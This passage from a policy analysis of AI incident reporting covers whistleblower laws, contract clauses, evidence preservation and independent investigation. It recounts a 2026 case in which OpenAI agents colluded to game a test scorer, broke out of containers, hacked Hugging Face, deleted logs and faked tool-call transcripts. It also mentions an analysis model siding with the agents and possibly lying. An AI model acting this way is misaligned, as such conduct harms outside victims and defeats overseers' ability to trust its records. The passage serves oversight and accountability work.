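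The clause does not mention AI, but it defines a cyber incident by its effect on a system or its data, regardless of who or what caused it. It would apply if a supplier's AI agent leaked defense files from the supplier's own network, but probably not if the agent broke into an unrelated company.

Another standard clause, used in larger federal contracts, requires suppliers to tell an agency's inspector general when they have credible evidence of fraud, bribery, conflicts of interest, illegal gifts or false claims for payment connected with the contract. Hacking is not on the list, so a break-in by an AI agent would not by itself require disclosure. But if a supplier billed an agency for safeguards it knew were missing, that might be a false claim.

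CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require civilian agencies to notify CISA within one hour of identifying an incident that may have compromised their systems, including systems that contractors run. An agency can give the cause as "unknown" at first. The guidelines date from 2017, and their list of attack methods has no entry for an AI agent acting on its own, so an agency would have to report one under "other". More importantly, the hour starts when the agency identifies the incident, so the deadline doesn't help if only the supplier knows, unless the contract requires the supplier to tell the agency.

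A supplier may fear that reporting an incident will lose it the contract. In a hypothetical case, a company has $50 million left to earn on a contract with an agency. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the agency will cancel after a report, reporting has an expected cost of $15 million. If it thinks silence carries a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure would certainly lead to cancellation, silence has an expected cost of $10 million, so the company would keep quiet.

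The contract could change that calculation by barring the agency from cancelling, or giving a bad performance rating, merely because the supplier filed a report on time. If this cut the chance of cancellation to 10%, reporting would cost the supplier an expected $5 million, while silence would still cost $10 million. The agency would still need to be able to cancel if the model itself was unsafe. Every bidder should also accept the same terms, because otherwise the most careful bidder might look like the riskiest.

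Contracts can also penalize companies for failing to report. Under the existing disclosure rule, a company that knowingly hides a listed violation can lose the right to bid for federal work, and agencies could extend that penalty to AI incidents. For a company that relies on government business, this would be far more serious than California's $1 million fine. But contract terms do little to protect a company from pressure from other parts of government, such as export controls.

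### The developer's own staff

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to whistleblower laws that protect people who report crimes but not those who report dangers that are still legal.

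SB 53 partly addresses both complaints. Its whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The table compares the main protections, using the text of US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) for the federal bill.

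| | California | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; any employee who reports a violation of law | Under the Whistleblower Directive, people who work under EU law, including contractors and former staff; under the Code, anyone who learned of a risk through work for a signatory | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
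| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a violation of law | Breaches of the AI Act; under the Code, systemic risks | Violations of federal law; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger"; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and responsible colleagues; for violations of law, any government agency | National authorities or the AI Office, and internal channels; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers and responsible colleagues |
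| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees; fines of up to $10,000 | Depends on national law; the Code has no remedy of its own | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation |
| Status | In force | The directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026; the Code is voluntary | Not law |

An OpenAI engineer who had wanted to warn California about the agents' message board in June might well not have been protected. Handling alerts probably put the engineer in the protected group, though LawAI expects that courts may have to decide how far the group extends. But the engineer would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the state's high bar for a catastrophic risk, and few people would have believed that about a message board. Nor did OpenAI clearly break any law by not reporting it.

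The federal act would make this easier. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that OpenAI had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer would not have to predict a catastrophe, though it is debatable whether the danger was specific enough before the agents attacked anyone.

Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether federal law would protect such a warning today. One existing statute protects employees of federal contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Leading AI developers sell to the government, so some of their staff may already have this protection. It's uncertain how closely the danger must relate to the contract, and the statute excludes some intelligence work.

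The biggest gap in California's whistleblower protections is the exclusion of contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members, but the final amendment removed both. It adds that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* mistakenly says the law protects contractors. SB 53 also does not mention former employees. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and serious risks to even one person, so a contractor in Manhattan may be better protected than one doing the same job in San Francisco.

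Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 helps employees in the cases it covers. Once an employee shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

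The remedies for a successful employee are less certain. LawAI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the law provides no compensatory or punitive damages. The $10,000 fine is trivial for a large developer.

Large developers in California must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. But a safety team may be small enough for a manager to guess who wrote a report, and LawAI observes that nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to find out.

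In Europe, whistleblowers can write to the AI Office through an online tool. No figures on its use appear to be public. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use it too, but would be protected from retaliation only by the Code's voluntary commitment, because the directive covers people employed under EU law.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal act expressly protects someone who goes to the press. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would add that protection when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Going public can be effective. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned of existential risk. Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said his resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate. Later that month,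 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

An agency would usually learn more from an employee who could report specific facts and keep the job than from one who resigned. A resignation gives officials no logs to examine, and someone who has left can no longer check the company's records.

### Duplicates, leaks and concealment

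If a developer, its tester, a cloud company and two employees all report the same break-in, a busy office could mistake it for five separate ones. This is mostly a clerical problem. CISA already gives agencies a tracking number within an hour of receiving a report, and an AI office could do the same. The developer would pass the number to its tester and suppliers to include in their own reports. Employees reporting in secret would not have it, so officials would have to match their reports by date and system.

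Some duplication is also useful, because a tester's report could fill in what a developer left out or did not know. Air traffic staff fill similar gaps in some wildlife strike reports.

Leaks are a better reason to limit the number of reporters. Each extra copy of a report gives hackers another chance to learn about an unfixed weakness, or rivals another chance to learn how a model works. Testers and suppliers could reduce the risk by sending only the date, the developer's name, the affected system and a note of what evidence they hold, and keeping the logs until officials ask for them.

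Whistleblowers need their identities kept secret as well as their evidence. SB 53 exempts their reports from public records requests, but LawAI found no rule requiring the attorney general's channel to keep their identities confidential. California could add one without waiting for Congress.

Independent reports are most valuable when a developer tries to hide something. A tester's logs could expose a developer's misleading report, as the video did in the Cruise case. A manager who knows that the tester must file within three days also has much less to gain from staying silent. But testers can report only incidents they saw. In a case like the Medicare breach, which did not involve an outside tester, an employee might be the only independent reporter.

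## What has to happen after a report is filed?

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat unopened in an Australian government inbox for about 36 hours. A report has no effect until someone reads it, judges how urgent it is and acts. After that, someone has to work out what the agent did, check that the developer has fixed the cause, and warn others who could make the same mistake. Existing AI laws cover the developer's filing of the report in some detail but don't specify most of the later steps.

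### The first hours

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, but it sets no deadline for Cal OES to read the report and lists no steps for following up.

The receiving office has to decide which reports to handle first. Suppose three arrive on a Friday afternoon. In the first, an agent has deleted a company's files, and its developer has already shut it down. In the second, an agent is still inside a hospital's network but hasn't damaged anything. In the third, hundreds of agents are swapping messages on a message board inside a developer's own systems. The hospital report is more urgent than the one about deleted files, even though it involves less damage, because the agent is still in the network. The events of July are a good reason to review the third report before Monday as well.

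The developer must take most emergency action, because it controls the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that developers build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity, and set automatic responses to defined scenarios. Executives should also help decide whether to pause or restart a project, after learning the risks, as Johnson reports. If OpenAI had done this before restarting its cybersecurity tests on July 7, its leaders might have learned about the message board.

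Victims also have to act. On December 3, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA had issued new guidance as government agencies and critical infrastructure faced more attacks that use AI.

A government can warn other organizations that run the same vulnerable software, or ask a cloud company to cut off an agent's traffic. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) calls for a government agency to help contain the incident and later take part in corrections. California can't order a shutdown, although the state's November report recommends giving it that power. The EU's AI Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, but only if the AI Act applies to the model.

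If an intrusion seems to involve another country, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends contacting that country through a prearranged technical channel before blaming anyone publicly. A badly contained test could look a lot like an attack by a foreign government.

### What an investigator needs to see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, is the best public account of how well evidence from AI agents holds up. The table lists the main records an investigator would want and what happened to them in that case.

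| Record | What it helps establish | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether anyone told the agent to do it | Clear for the original task, but agents also gave each other assignments |
| Tool calls (the commands an agent runs) and their results | What the agent did | At least 96 transcripts contained faked tool calls |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent did it | The investigators could read it, but OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts |
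| Timestamps | The order of events across agents | Transcripts gave approximate start and end times; the investigators estimated the rest |
| Storage and network logs | Which agents and outside systems were in contact | OpenAI copied the main message board on July 20, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it |
| The model itself, in the same version | Whether it would do the same again | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model |
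| Monitoring alerts | What the company could have known, and when | Outside the inquiry's scope |

The faked tool calls deserve the most attention. Some agents tried to delete logs inside their containers (the isolated environments they ran in), which achieved little because OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere. Others broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that executed commands, so the transcript recorded the command an agent appeared to issue while a different one ran. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

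All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests like this one, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An investigator therefore needs both transcripts stored out of the agents' reach and a second record to compare them with, such as network traffic or a log from the machine that ran the commands.

Companies also need to keep records long enough for someone to use them. SB 53's five-year rule covers safety documents, not agents' logs. The EU Code's five-year rule covers records of serious incidents, so it helps only when a company knows an incident occurred. If Anthropic had kept transcripts for only 90 days, the period in the Pentagon's contract clause, it would not have found its January incident.

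The preservation rule that GovAI proposes would therefore need a minimum period. A year would have covered every known incident of 2026. But storage at this scale is expensive, and customers' conversations raise privacy problems that internal tests mostly don't. A law could require companies to keep records of training, testing and internal use for a year, keep customers' data for a shorter period, and stop deletion immediately once they suspect an incident. No federal standard exists to copy yet, and NIST still listed evidence collection as future work in November.

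### Whose agent was it?

Hugging Face at first blamed an "external AI agent" and suspected that a frontier lab was behind it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*. The agents had gone through Modal, a company that rents out computing power. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, one of Modal's customers had left open a service that let anyone on the internet run code. Hugging Face's own logs could hardly have shown who was responsible, because tracing an attack back to such a service leads to another victim rather than to the attacker.

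The investigators also had trouble telling the agents apart, even with OpenAI's records. The agents chose their own names, and several used variations on "PHASEONE". The investigators first thought the word referred to a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it usually meant one particular agent. To check which agent had written which message, they took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one.

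Different agents also did different parts of the work. One found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to make the server leak data, another reproduced the leak, and a third got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers. This division hardly matters legally when one company runs all the agents, but it would matter a great deal if they belonged to two companies, as in the British test where OpenAI's model used a token that another developer's agent had left in public.

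Developers could make attribution more reliable, as GovAI wants, by attaching a verifiable identifier to their agents' internet traffic, but an agent that has escaped through someone else's computer may no longer carry one. A simpler measure in the federal guidance is for developers to set up a channel where affected outsiders can report an incident. This would help because the victim's logs and the developer's logs are much more useful together.

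### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had originally offered only two days. It gave them transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, let them question nine researchers, and provided about $400,000 worth of access to its models for analyzing the data. METR took no payment.

The extra visits changed the results considerably. For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they got 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have described a much smaller sample, selected by the company under investigation.

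It found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of large group projects to fool the test's automated scorer. Agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognized it was outside their task.

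The inquiry also bears on California's deception category. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with transcripts was to fool the scorer, not people. Arnold and Llerena later wrote that the goal "wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Both descriptions can be true, and a lawyer could argue from either. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to reconsider its view of the breach in light of these findings.

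The inquiry was severely limited. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The inquiry formally covered June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but the inquiry did not cover this or how training had produced the behavior.

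The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is defensible, but rerunning it under controlled conditions is one of the few ways to test an explanation of why it attacked.

There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, to analyze it. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was malicious. METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

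OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But it also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected its judgment calls in drafting. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, objected to calling the result independent, and one wrote that no other industry would call it that.

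That criticism seems too harsh on the findings, several of which embarrassed OpenAI, and METR stands by them. It is fair about the arrangement, because OpenAI chose the investigators, the period and the access, and another company could decline to invite anyone. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, an established security company, to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but CrowdStrike was working at OpenAI's request.

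### A standing investigator

The usual model for something stronger is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, determines the probable cause and recommends changes, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. It can subpoena evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. NTSB's final report on the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026).

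Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for AI. It could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and stay within the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has also argued that an investigative board could find the root causes of significant incidents. Johnson links to coverage of a bill for a federal body that would investigate AI-driven hacks. States could act as well, and the Aspen Institute has written a framework for them, according to Fox-Sowell, in *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*

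The METR inquiry is the best argument for such a body. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the June transcripts and the monitoring alerts, chosen its own questions, and analyzed the data with a model that was not involved. It also could have written bluntly without worrying about whether it would be invited back. METR had already proposed that companies log these incidents and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

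Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that broad mandates can burden companies, produce little useful information and invite lawsuits. He was discussing a proposed incident database in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. He prefers a focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena propose, so his objection applies mostly to a body that investigates everything.

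Speed is a bigger problem, because the NTSB took about a year to finish investigating the collision, and a developer may replace its model in a few months. An AI investigator would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks. It would also collect details of how companies train their models, which would make it a target for spies.

The NTSB can't make anyone follow its recommendations, either. Several times over two decades, it has recommended equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, but the FAA had still not required it when the board's chair testified about the collision, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. Congress was considering a bill to require the equipment. An investigator of AI incidents with no regulator to enforce its recommendations would be in the same position, though its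 findings would at least be public.

On balance, the case for a small investigative body looks strong, provided it takes only the worst incidents. The NTSB supports more than 1,000 domestic investigations at a time, according to its budget request, while only about ten serious AI incidents are known from 2026.

### Checking the fix and telling the others

When Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software fix, the vehicle safety regulator could open an inquiry. Cal OES has no comparable role, because SB 53 does not require developers to correct the cause of the incidents they report. Under the federal guidance, developers should verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent, but nobody checks whether they do. GovAI recommends requiring a plan to fix each failure and following up to make sure the developer carries it out.

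GovAI also wants the lessons to reach the rest of the industry, which the EU rules do not routinely require. For example, OpenAI's agents communicated through Artifactory, a store of software packages that does not keep its users' activity separate. Any developer whose agents share a store like that may have the same problem, and a two-sentence notice would warn them without revealing how OpenAI trains its models.

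The Frontier Model Forum's members already have an agreement under which they could send such a notice, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they implement or use it. The agreement covers only members, so a university or a testing company running its own agents would have to get the notice from someone else.

### Who may pass a report on

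California may send incident reports to the federal government, but it must restrict summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models to staff who need them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security. If a summary described a model that had started deceiving its developers without causing a reportable incident, Cal OES might not be allowed to show it to the federal specialists who test for deception. A narrow amendment could let states forward the summaries to named federal offices that accept the same confidentiality rules.

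The most detailed mandatory report of an incident at an American company may currently go to EU regulators, because the EU Code calls for root causes, while the state laws call for only a few lines. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the European Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with non-EU governments that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Governments would have to negotiate these agreements before an emergency. Arnold and Llerena think the effort would be worthwhile for the United States and its close allies. Such an agreement would clearly have been useful to Australia if the AI Office had learned of the Medicare breach first.

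### What the public should learn

Details that would help an attacker or a competitor should stay secret for a while. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes requiring a specific reason for secrecy and a later review, so that "security" can't be used as an excuse to withhold details indefinitely.

Publication lets people outside government agencies ask questions. Within days of OpenAI's first statement, the researcher Stephen Casper and others raised questions about it. Some of these, such as what the agents' instructions were, were among the seven that METR later answered.

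Readers then improved on the published inquiry. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the test's public code does include the check the agents were trying to fool, so their guess was reasonable, although OpenAI hadn't used that check. Another argued for retiring the test because its creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, which pushes agents toward cheating.

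An investigator could use METR's method for trade secrets, in which OpenAI decided what to remove and METR stated whether the removals mattered. But it would be better for the investigator to decide what to remove, after hearing the company's objections.

### Who is there to read it

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many people work on AI incidents. The Hugging Face inquiry gives some idea of how much work a large case takes. Three specialists had six days on site, and their AI tools produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that the specialists struggled to check. Computing for ten cases of that size a year would cost about $4 million, which governments can afford, and most cases would be far smaller.

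Qualified people are scarcer. The Carnegie guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and others names 18 writers and advisers, of whom one has since joined Cal OES, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors, which would help a small office handle a large case. The office should choose and pay those auditors itself, because an auditor who needs the developer's goodwill to get the next job has the same problem METR had.
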